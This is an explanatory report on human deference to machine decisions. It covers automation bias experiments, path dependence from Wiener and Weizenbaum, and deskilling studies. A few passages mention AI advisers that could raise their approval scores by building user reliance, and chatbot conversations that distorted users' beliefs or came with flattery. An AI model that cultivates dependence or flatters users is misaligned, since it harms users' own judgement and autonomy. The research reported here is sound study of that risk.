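# Deference to machine decisions and the persistence of early technological choices

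## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

An organisation hands a decision to a machine when it lets a computer program settle a question that a person used to settle. Lenders do this when they use a program to grade loan applications, and hospitals do it when they use one to rank patients by urgency. The handover can be whole or partial, and it can happen in practice while the written rules still say that a person decides. Psychologists, economists, historians of technology and political theorists have studied how such handovers happen and how hard they are to reverse.

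A hypothetical city benefits office receives 1,000 applications for income support a week. Ten caseworkers read them, spending about twenty minutes on each. The law's only rule on the matter is that a caseworker decides every application. The office then buys a program that compares each application with past ones and gives it a risk score from 0 to 100. A high score means that similar applications often turned out to be mistaken or fraudulent. Over the next six years, the office uses the score in four ways.

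| Stage | What the program does | What the caseworker does | If the caseworker does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows the score beside income and rent | Reads the file and decides | The application waits |
| Recommends | Shows "pay" or "refuse" along with the score | Accepts the recommendation or picks the other answer | The application waits |
| Decides unless overruled | Fills in the decision and sends the letter after two days | Can stop the letter by giving a written reason | The program's answer takes effect |
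| Decides alone | Sends the letter at once | Sees the file only if the applicant appeals | The program's answer takes effect |

The last column matters most. An overworked caseworker causes delays while the program only informs or recommends, but causes refusals once the program decides unless overruled, because only disagreeing then takes effort. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, a collection of expert essays, Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist at SRI International, divides AI systems more coarsely into those that operate on their own, such as recommender systems, and those that make suggestions to people who keep ultimate control, as in medical diagnosis. The benefits office would count as human-controlled under that scheme for most of the six years, a classification that would leave out nearly everything that happened there.

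### How authority moves while the rule stays put

The sentence in the law stays the same through the first three stages. Even when the program fills in the decision, the letter carries the name of the caseworker on duty, who had two days to stop it. But the staffing changes. Ten caseworkers at 35 hours a week have 350 hours, enough to read 1,050 files properly. Suppose the score seems to work, and the manager leaves vacancies unfilled until four caseworkers remain. They have 140 hours, enough for 420 files. For the other 580 applications, they glance at the recommendation and sign. The caseworkers keep formal authority over all 1,000 applications, but the program now has the real authority, meaning the power to determine the outcome, over more than half of them.

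An auditor could check whether the caseworkers or the program are making the decisions. She would take a sample of closed files, change only the score, and give them to caseworkers who had not seen them before. Then she would restore the score and change a fact that ought to matter, such as the applicant's rent. If the decisions change with the score but not with the rent, the program is deciding, regardless of who has the legal authority to decide. Counting how often caseworkers overrule the program would be easier, but a low count is ambiguous, because caseworkers who read every page and agree with a good program also rarely overrule it.

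Authority can also pass to a machine even when people have enough time to decide. Caseworkers may once have telephoned an applicant whose payslip was missing, but the new screen offers only "pay" and "refuse". Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, another essayist published by Pew Research Center, expects that the most common situation by 2035 will be one in which people choose freely among options the system has already narrowed and believe they are in control. He adds that the loss may be minor as long as people can still do something the system doesn't offer, and know that they can.

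Handing a decision to a machine is not by definition a mistake. Cascio also describes a society that has seen machines decide better than people and knowingly gives their choices greater weight. He does not treat this as a failure, though he would not advise it with the systems that existed when he wrote.

In this report, a *handover*, or delegation, means giving a machine, formally or just in practice, all or part of a decision that a person used to make. *Deference* means accepting a machine's recommendation in place of one's own judgement, whether or not that is wise. A caseworker who accepts recommendations that are right nineteen times in twenty is deferring, and may be doing her job well. Automation bias is the psychologists' term for something narrower, relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants.

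*Exit cost* is everything the office would have to spend or lose to stop using the program and get a workable alternative running. It does not include the licence fee. To go back, the office would have to hire and train six caseworkers, rewrite its forms, pay off the supplier and live through a backlog. The exit cost grows with each vacancy left unfilled, even if the program never changes. *Drift* is change that results from many separate decisions, made without anyone choosing the overall outcome. A manager bought a score, a finance director froze hiring, and a supplier shipped an update that filled in the form. No one at any meeting proposed that a program should determine who receives income support. The political theorist Langdon Winner applied the word to technology in this sense in the 1970s.

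### Three claims that can come apart

Arguments about machine decisions often fail to separate three claims. The first is that deference tends to grow, so people who follow a machine's advice on some questions today will later follow it more readily and on more questions. The second is that early choices tend to persist. Economists call this path dependence when the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. The third is advice that supporters usually present as following from the other two, which is that people should choose early and deliberately which decisions to hand over, before habit and the difficulty of changing course limit their options.

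Growing deference and persistence can each occur without the other. The caseworkers might accept 80 per cent of recommendations in the first year and 98 per cent in the fourth, yet the office could still drop the program at short notice because it rents it by the month and keeps all ten caseworkers practised at deciding applications themselves. Alternatively, the caseworkers might distrust the score and overrule it daily, but the office might be unable to drop the program because the ministry's payment system now rejects any application without a score.

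The advice depends least on the other two claims. It could be wrong even if deference grows and early choices persist. In its first year the office has seen few appeals and does not know which applicants the score gets wrong, so a firm early decision might lock in a bad arrangement that an inexpensive trial would have exposed. The advice could also be right even if early choices do not persist, because applicants may be owed a say in how the office will judge them before it starts. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A psychologist's finding that people trust a screen too much is not evidence about contracts, and a historian's finding that an old standard survived its rivals does not show that anyone could have picked a better one at the time. The most ambitious thesis in the field, gradual disempowerment, holds that humanity could lose influence over its institutions through many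 small handovers to AI. It requires both growing deference and the persistence of early choices.

### Wiener: criticism that comes too late

The worry about handing decisions to machines is much older than risk scores. In December 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a lecture on it in Chicago, and the journal *Science* printed a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked an assumption he met everywhere, that machines made by people must remain under human control because people can intervene and change policy at any time.

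Wiener's argument starts from the observation that machines already acted faster and more precisely than people over a limited range. He allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, sooner or later, but they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task. Human criticism is then still possible but has no effect, just as a working brake doesn't help a driver who reacts too slowly to avoid hitting a wall.

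Wiener's example of a learning machine was a checkers program that reviewed its past games and changed the weight it gave to features such as pieces gained or lost. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, such programs could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that when a machine learns, its designer loses an effective understanding of many of the steps by which it reaches its result, and so can't foresee harm in time to prevent it.

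Wiener then argued that the power to intervene is useless without information about when to use it, a point that discussions of off-switches tend to skip. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. With a machine that handles data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He concluded that if we cannot interfere efficiently once the machine has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. This condition has become famous among people who work on AI safety.

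The danger of handing a decision to a machine depends on how long correction takes compared with how long the damage takes, so it can arise in slow processes as well as split-second ones. In one of Wiener's own examples, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The benefits office has the same problem. Its program scores an application in an instant, but a wrongly refused applicant appeals some months later, and by the time a pattern shows in the appeals, the office has sent thousands of letters.

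Wiener also used slavery to illustrate how authority can shift while the formal rule stays the same. Slaveholders want a slave who is both intelligent and wholly obedient, but he thought nobody could fully have both. He supposed that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have directed his master's actions, even though the Roman legally owned him.

The lecture's evidence is thin, consisting of fables, analogies and one family of game-playing programs. Its claim is also narrower than later readers sometimes suggest. Wiener held that people may lack the time and information to correct a machine. He did not say that they grow more willing to defer to it over time, and he said little about how difficult or expensive it is to remove a machine. He did expect supervision to be hard work. In an excerpt from his later book *God & Golem, Inc.*, which The Marginalian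 (2019) reprints, he warned that people should not look forward to lying in a hammock while robots wait on them, and that the help of machines would make supreme demands on human honesty and intelligence.

### Weizenbaum: institutions that grow around the machine

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote about the cost of removing a computer system. According to Diana ben-Aaron's 1985 profile, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, he designed the first computerised banking system before he wrote ELIZA, the program that imitated a psychotherapist and made him well known.

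Twelve years after Wiener's article, Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, quoted its passage on belated criticism and declared that the situation it described had arrived. He contrasted programs that rest on a stated theory, such as the applied mathematics program Mathlab, with the large systems on which governments and armies relied. A user who doubted Mathlab's answer could dispute the mathematics. Teams of programmers had patched the large systems together over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the systems came into use. No single person or small group understood them.

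Weizenbaum concluded that people now made decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and that these rules had become "immune to change" because anyone who altered a system without understanding it would probably break it. His everyday example was the operating systems of certain large computers, which nobody liked but nobody could replace or substantially change because too many people depended on them. The stakes were higher with military and government systems. He wrote that policy makers had given up their decisions to a technology they did not understand, while keeping the illusion that they still posed the questions and answered them. He gave no figures for how many systems could no longer be changed.

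In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum extended the argument from programs to institutions. In the central passage, which Nicholas Carr quotes in *Eliza's World* (2008), he argued that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it is so enmeshed in the structure's vital parts that removing it would fatally damage the whole. Weizenbaum admitted that this is close to a tautology, but thought it worth stating because it reminds people that bringing a computer into a complex activity may be an "irreversible commitment". He also argued that postwar American society could have survived without computers, but government and business embraced them so eagerly that society soon needed them to survive in the form they had helped give it.

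Weizenbaum's main example is a memorandum to the US Navy, which the blog post *computer power conserves power* (2021) recounts. In it, the engineer J. W. Forrester argued that, whatever the merits of human judgement, messages travelled too slowly through a human organisation to keep up with modern air warfare. Weizenbaum answered that speed had been a problem only for one way of organising the work. The military could have stopped making some of those decisions, or passed them down to smaller units closer to events. The computer let it keep central planning and avoid the question of whether to reorganise.

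He believed the same pattern held more widely. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in Felix Stalder's *Computers as conservative technologies* (1999), that the pressures of postwar growth could have encouraged political innovation, but that the computer came "just in time" to spare existing institutions from having to innovate.

One of his cases closely resembles the benefits office. In a passage quoted by World Remixed (2007), he suggested that without computers, neighbourhoods might have run welfare by human judgement, or someone might have thought of removing much of the need for it with a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a set level. This adds missed alternatives to the idea of exit cost. The invented office could estimate the cost of rehiring six caseworkers, but it could not easily estimate the value of a simpler benefit that nobody designed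 because the program kept the complicated one running.

The example is also the weakest part of Weizenbaum's history. The idea of a negative income tax already existed, since the economist Milton Friedman had proposed one in 1962, and Weizenbaum's argument relies heavily on the word "perhaps". He showed that computers kept certain institutions going, but he was guessing that better ones would have replaced them without computers.

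Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, raised a different objection in a reply published alongside Carr's essay. He replaced "computer" with "printing" throughout Weizenbaum's passage on indispensability. The passage still read as true, and he thought "writing" or "the alphabet" would have worked as well. Kelly inferred that we shouldn't worry about a technology just because it is pervasive, indispensable and irreversible. He is right about that, and Weizenbaum's argument lacks a separate reason to think the commitment was a bad one. But Kelly fully accepts that such commitments persist. His further claim that the record of printing and writing gives reason to celebrate is weaker, because it rests on a few old cases judged by people who grew up with books.

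Weizenbaum never thought the outcome was inevitable. In the 1972 article he called the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" thoroughly immoral, and in the book he described a time when businesses could easily have chosen otherwise. In his account, quoted in *computer power conserves power*, managers in the first decade of business computing often studied their own operations closely to find out what their new computers should do. He wrote that a great many of these studies, though he gave no count, found ways to improve the work without a computer, sometimes radically. The managers often installed the computers anyway, for reasons of fashion or prestige.

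## Why people follow a machine's advice

After an office installs a program, its staff choose many times a day whether to follow its advice. Psychologists who study that choice worry mainly about automation bias and sort the mistakes it causes into two kinds. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong advice, and an *error of omission* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the invented benefits office, a caseworker makes an error of commission if she refuses an eligible applicant because the screen shows "refuse". She makes an error of omission if the program gives a low risk score to an application with a forged payslip and she pays it without opening the file.

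Researchers found both errors of omission and errors of commission in aviation and in monitoring tasks with older, non-AI automation, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on more than 100 experts. Errors of omission are harder to count because a study must give people a chance to notice something the machine left out. Three recent experiments, on office work, aircraft identification and pathology, measured only errors of commission.

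### How agreeing becomes the easy choice

A recommendation lets a busy person turn her attention elsewhere. A caseworker with a hundred files to close can treat the machine's score as a check already done and use the time saved to make phone calls. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research has tied automation bias to people doing several tasks at once, but that it also occurs when people have only one task. Distraction therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the difficulty of checking the machine's output may also matter.

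Checking a machine's advice takes effort, and disagreeing with it often takes more. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a correction requires extra work. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and asked each to check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures. Every screen showed a table from a company report and a figure that an AI had supposedly read from it. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control which ones were wrong.

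Some participants only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right ones. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and missed more wrong figures. They also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones, and were slightly more accurate, at 68 per cent against 66. The difference in accuracy disappeared after adjustment for the participants' characteristics.

Bengio and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of automation bias. They report the fall in corrections but not the accuracy figures. The extra work made people more willing to accept any suggestion, right or wrong, but it did not measurably reduce their accuracy overall. It is also unclear how much the result depends on the advice coming from a machine, because every participant saw suggestions labelled as AI and none checked a colleague's figures. Survey researchers have long known that respondents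 tend to pick whichever answer spares them a follow-up question.

Participants missed far more errors when the check was harder. They caught 82 per cent of garbled numbers and about 77 per cent of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that took an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. For one table, the suggestion was right for a technical reason, and only 21 per cent of people accepted it. Most of those who rejected it had probably misunderstood the rules, which has little to do with trusting machines. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because it was too small or because people were already trying.

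Beck and colleagues conclude that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else they measured. They had asked 1,230 of the participants for their views on AI a week earlier. People who viewed AI and automation favourably missed more errors, and sceptics were more accurate. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. If most of the suggestions had been right, the same sceptics might have done worse than the enthusiasts.

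Most programs in daily use have a good record, which builds trust. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the research in 2016 and reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate program can still reduce the total number of mistakes, even if people check it less carefully. Suppose one program is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and the staff miss half of its mistakes, so five get through. If a better program is wrong in only 2 cases, just two mistakes get through even when the staff miss both.

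How quickly trust forms is less certain. In the emissions experiment, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven. This fits poorly with the view of Bengio and colleagues that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Three suggestions may have been too few for people to judge the system by, or the participants may have arrived with firm opinions about AI.

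Fear of blame probably also pushes people to agree with machines, though the evidence is indirect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcomes were the same. A caseworker who wrongly stops a program's letter has done something, in writing and under her own name. If she lets a wrong letter go out, she can blame the program. The research was about action and inaction in general, so applying it to people who overrule machines is an inference. The effect should also depend on which choice counts as doing nothing. A soldier whose screen recommends firing can reject the advice by holding fire, so fear of blame for acting would discourage the soldier from following it.

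### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, to find out whether future officers are as easy to mislead as other people. They compared the cadets with 702 people who were 25 or younger and had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Every participant looked at a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

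On the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, the civilians switched to a wrong answer from the algorithm 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent. These percentages appear to count rounds where the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the civilians switched 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent, adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and views and knowledge of AI. They also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that undue distrust was far more common than undue trust.

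The 45 per cent figure needs caution. Each person had five easy rounds, and the algorithm was the adviser in four-ninths of the experimental conditions, so 702 civilians should have produced about 1,560 easy rounds with advice from an algorithm. The paper's count is 1,592, which seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer, although its stated method was to select only rounds in which the two conflicted. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept their answer may count as having rejected good advice.

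The gap between the groups remains despite this problem. Wrong advice can mislead only someone who was right to begin with, and the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The cadets therefore probably had more chances to be misled, yet they were misled less often.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped the cadets do better than the civilians, but admit that they can't prove it. The gap may also reflect that the cadets answered three years later, when AI tools were much more familiar, and were better at recognising aircraft. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but a civilian who does barely better than chance has some reason to take advice.

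Whether the advice came from a machine or a human also made little difference. Civilians changed their answers in 12.1 per cent of rounds with an algorithm and 11.1 per cent with a human analyst, while cadets did so in 6.5 and 6.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Much of what looks like automation bias here may be a general willingness to take advice. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that its testing was unfinished. Civilians switched at about the same rate in both cases.

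### Correct judgements overturned

Experienced professionals also defer to wrong advice. Pathologists often estimate the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, because some genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. Direct DNA sequencing requires about 25 per cent tumour cells. If a pathologist estimates that a sample is above that threshold when it is below, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

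Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who worked in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with estimates from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each session, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

The experts made 560 judgements with AI help. In 38 of them, about 7 per cent, an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25 per cent line moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29 others, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one. Yet the experts' average error over all the images fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

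Both results can be true because counting how often estimates cross a single line is a crude measure. An expert who changes her estimate from 70 to 50 per cent when the truth is 45 has improved a great deal, but that improvement is not included in the count of crossings. But for a patient whose sample lies near the line, a crossing matters more than the average.

The 7 per cent figure understates how easily wrong advice misleads an expert, because it is a share of all the judgements, including those in which the AI was right. But chance may also have inflated the figure. People who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, and no group did the second round without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with its advice.

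Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, as 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without. Their average error was larger under the countdown, at 27.8 points against 19.4, but 19 cases in each condition is a small sample. Across all the images, people also moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were short of time. Other experiments have found less reliance on machines under time pressure, so Rosbach and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the task.

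### People who refuse the machine

Refusing a machine's good advice is called *algorithm aversion*. In one of the most serious examples, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

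In the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed human judgement overall. Four years later, Jennifer Logg and colleagues described the opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*. People in their experiments moved about 45 per cent of the way from their own estimate to the algorithm's. Rosbach and colleagues compare this with the roughly 30 per cent that people usually move towards advice, although the two figures come from different tasks.

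Both papers are older than today's chatbots. Their findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail, while someone who hasn't may take its advice readily, assuming that machines are competent and consistent. What people see first can also matter. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

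A person's skill and confidence also matter. In the pathology experiment, the more experienced people relied on the AI less, and so did people who had felt confident working alone. But the experts felt surer of their answers with the AI's help, and those who felt surest while using it relied on it most. The link between confidence and reliance can therefore depend on when researchers ask about confidence. Knowledge of AI also has an uneven effect. In their 2024 analysis of the full survey of 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn compared the pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who overrate the little they know about a subject.

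### When following is the right choice

Following a wrong recommendation can be reasonable if the machine is usually right and the person cannot tell that this case is different. So none of these rates shows by itself that people rely on machines too much.

For a yes-or-no decision the test is simple. When the person and the machine disagree, one of them must be right. Overruling therefore raises accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the cases she overrules. Suppose the benefits program is right 90 per cent of the time, a caseworker working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 applications:

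| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Caseworker right** | 720 | 80 |
| **Caseworker wrong** | 180 | 20 |

She and the program disagree on 260 applications, and she is right on 80 of them, about 31 per cent. If she always follows the program, 900 decisions are correct. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she corrects 80 wrong decisions but reverses 180 correct ones, which leaves 800 correct.

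This holds whether or not their mistakes are related. She gets 100 fewer decisions right than the program does, so the decisions that only the program gets right must outnumber those that only she gets right by 100. Anyone less accurate overall than the machine is therefore right in fewer than half of their disagreements with it. With these numbers, she can't be right in more than a third.

She can still improve on the program by overruling it selectively. Suppose she overrules it only 50 times, when she has telephoned an employer and learned something the program had no data on, and she is right in 40 of those cases. The office gains 40 correct decisions and loses 10, so 930 are right. In general, if she overrules a share *o* of all decisions and is right in a share *r* of those, accuracy is 0.90 + *o*(2*r* − 1). Overruling therefore raises accuracy only when *r* is above one half, even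 if a law requires her to review every file.

In the pathology experiment, experts followed the AI's advice and moved their estimates across the 25 per cent line 67 times. The AI was right in 29 of those cases, or 43 per cent, so judged only by which side of the line they chose, the experts would have done better to keep their original estimates.

The one-half rule assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If refusing an eligible applicant does five times as much harm as paying an ineligible one, the caseworker should overturn a refusal whenever she thinks the applicant has more than a one-in-six chance of being eligible, because at one in six the expected harms are equal. The rule also changes when there are more than two possible answers, because the caseworker and the machine may both be wrong. She then needs only to be right more often than the machine in the cases where she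 overrules it.

With numerical estimates, people can also move part of the way towards the machine's answer. If two estimates are independent, unbiased and equally accurate, their average has half the variance of either one, so moving halfway makes sense. The pathologists came close to this. In a statistical model of their final answers, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues call the pull towards the AI *anchoring*, the tendency to stay near a number one has seen, but a weight of that size is not in itself an error. However, the pathologists also moved towards the AI's bad estimates, though less strongly, so they needed to vary the weight more from image to image.

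To apply any of these rules, people have to learn how often they are right when they disagree with the machine. This is hard for a caseworker in the benefits office, because a wrongly refused applicant who never appeals leaves no record of a mistake. She may go on trusting the program, or her own judgement, without finding out that she shouldn't.

### How reliance can grow with use

Most experiments last a few minutes or a few sessions, while people at work may use the same program for years. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes how reliance might build up over repeated use with a short equation:

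e(t+1) = (1 − d) e(t) + h (1 − e(t))

Here e(t) is the share of advice a person follows in round t. In each round, a fraction d of her existing reliance fades, and a fraction h of her remaining independence turns into reliance. As reliance grows, less independence is left to convert, so each round adds less reliance than the one before.

If, for illustration, h = 0.10 and d = 0.05, the equation becomes e(t+1) = 0.10 + 0.85 e(t). A person who starts at 0 follows 10 per cent of the advice after one round, 18.5 per cent after two, about 37 per cent after five and just over 53 per cent after ten. The share settles at h/(h + d), about 67 per cent, where the gain in each round equals the loss.

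If she stops using the program, h becomes 0 and her reliance shrinks by 5 per cent a round. Her reliance takes between four and five rounds to climb from 0 to one third, but between thirteen and fourteen to fall from two thirds to one third. In this model, reliance always builds faster than it fades, because h and d together set the speed of the climb, while only d sets the speed of the fall.

Oberman calls the equation a deliberate caricature and gives the example of a driver who stops checking directions because they are usually right, then a year later can't find the way alone. The equation has no term for accuracy, so it predicts that reliance grows just as fast when the advice is bad. Dietvorst's experiments suggest that visible mistakes should raise d. If d rose to 0.20, reliance would settle at 0.33 instead of 0.67.

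In the model, high reliance isn't necessarily excessive, either. If the caseworker followed the program in a random two thirds of cases and used her own judgement in the rest, she would be right about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if she always followed it. Oberman also proves that, in his model, an adviser rewarded for users' approval can score higher by building their reliance than by always giving the most helpful answer, if the relationship lasts long enough.

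### Deference in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of ordinary use so far, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team had Claude models read and rate the conversations.

Sharma and colleagues are concerned with *situational disempowerment*, in which a person comes to hold false beliefs about her situation, makes value judgements that are not really her own, or acts against her own values. They do not count deference as harm, because people reasonably defer to doctors, and a person may lose a skill such as navigating by the stars without losing anything that matters to her. They could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly rated whether a conversation had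 the potential to lead to disempowerment.

Severe risks were rare. The most common, that of distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1 per cent of those on software development.

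In some conversations about relationships, users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner or a date, and appeared to send the assistant's text almost word for word. Some came back with regrets and said the message hadn't been them. There were signs that people had actually acted against their values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had adopted a distorted view of reality in 0.048 per cent. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice don't always return to tell the chatbot.

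The model's ratings are approximate. In the researchers' comparison, over 95 per cent fell within one level of the human ratings, but the scale has only four levels, so a model could confuse "mild" with "moderate" and still be counted as within one level.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. People may like being told what to do, or they may like the flattery that often came with it. Because the ratings were given on the spot, they can't show whether users would still approve later.

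The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know why. New Claude models came out at about that time, but different people may also have begun leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more. The researchers did not follow individual users over time, so the rise does not show that anyone deferred more the longer they used the assistant.

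## How skill is lost and when it can be recovered

If the hypothetical benefits office wanted to stop using its program, it could replace the six caseworkers it had lost. But the extra staff would be of little use if nobody there remembered how to decide an application without the program.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described how operators of automated industrial plants lose their skills. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who mostly watches the equipment and steps in when it fails. Stepping in takes skill, but people keep a skill by using it, and the automation has stopped them from doing so. Bainbridge observed that an operator who used to run a plant by hand may have become a beginner again after years of watching it run automatically.

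Operators take over from an automated system because something has gone wrong, so they need unusual skill when they are least prepared. Operators get the least practice on the most reliable systems, and Bainbridge concluded that these systems may therefore need the most spending on training. She also noticed that the first people to monitor automated plants had learned the job before automation, an advantage their successors would not have.

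A benefits caseworker is in the same position once the program decides claims on its own and she sees only the appeals. Many appeals will be unusual cases, such as a self-employed applicant whose income varies widely from month to month. Caseworkers used to learn to judge such cases by deciding hundreds of ordinary ones.

### What happens when the machine goes away

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI software that marks suspicious spots on the video can raise that rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

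Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how the same kind of software affected doctors' unaided work. At four Polish clinics, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a relative drop of about a fifth.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who worked without the software during the same months. The clinics also became busier, with 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Doctors in a hurry may miss more adenomas whether or not they use the software on other days, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Sánchez concludes that evidence of this kind does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

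A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 before using the software, 100 with it and 100 after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that tracks the adenoma detection rate and needs no laboratory test.

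| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the software was removed differed significantly from its starting rate. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain largely disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, and those three had found fewer polyps than most from the start. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the software to have a lasting teaching effect, but they did not find one.

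The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error around the experienced Norwegian doctors' final rate runs from about 23 to 31 per cent, so they could have suffered a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. An average over 100 examinations could also hide a dip in the first 20. For the inexperienced doctors, an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning in that time could have masked some loss. The software may also have done less harm in Norway because it did not measurably improve the experienced doctors' results while they had it, so they had little reason to rely on it.

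In contrast to the Polish study, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

A separate worry is that trainees may never acquire the skill at all. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised trial published by Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a Python library, a package of ready-made code, that was new to them. Only some could use an AI assistant. In a later quiz without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent, while those who had worked by hand averaged 67 per cent. The assistant saved about two minutes on the tasks, but this difference was not statistically significant.

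The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an engineer needs to check what a machine has written. Engineers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who only had it write the code. But the engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The quiz came straight after the task, so the trial cannot show whether the gap would have closed after a month on the job.

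In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that had long relied on software for its fixed-asset accounting, which tracks buildings, machines and other long-lived property and how their value falls over time. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants discovered that they had forgotten how to do the work. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was running. To recover the skill, the accountants had to work out again, on the job, the rules and calculations that the software had handled, while the accounts were still due.

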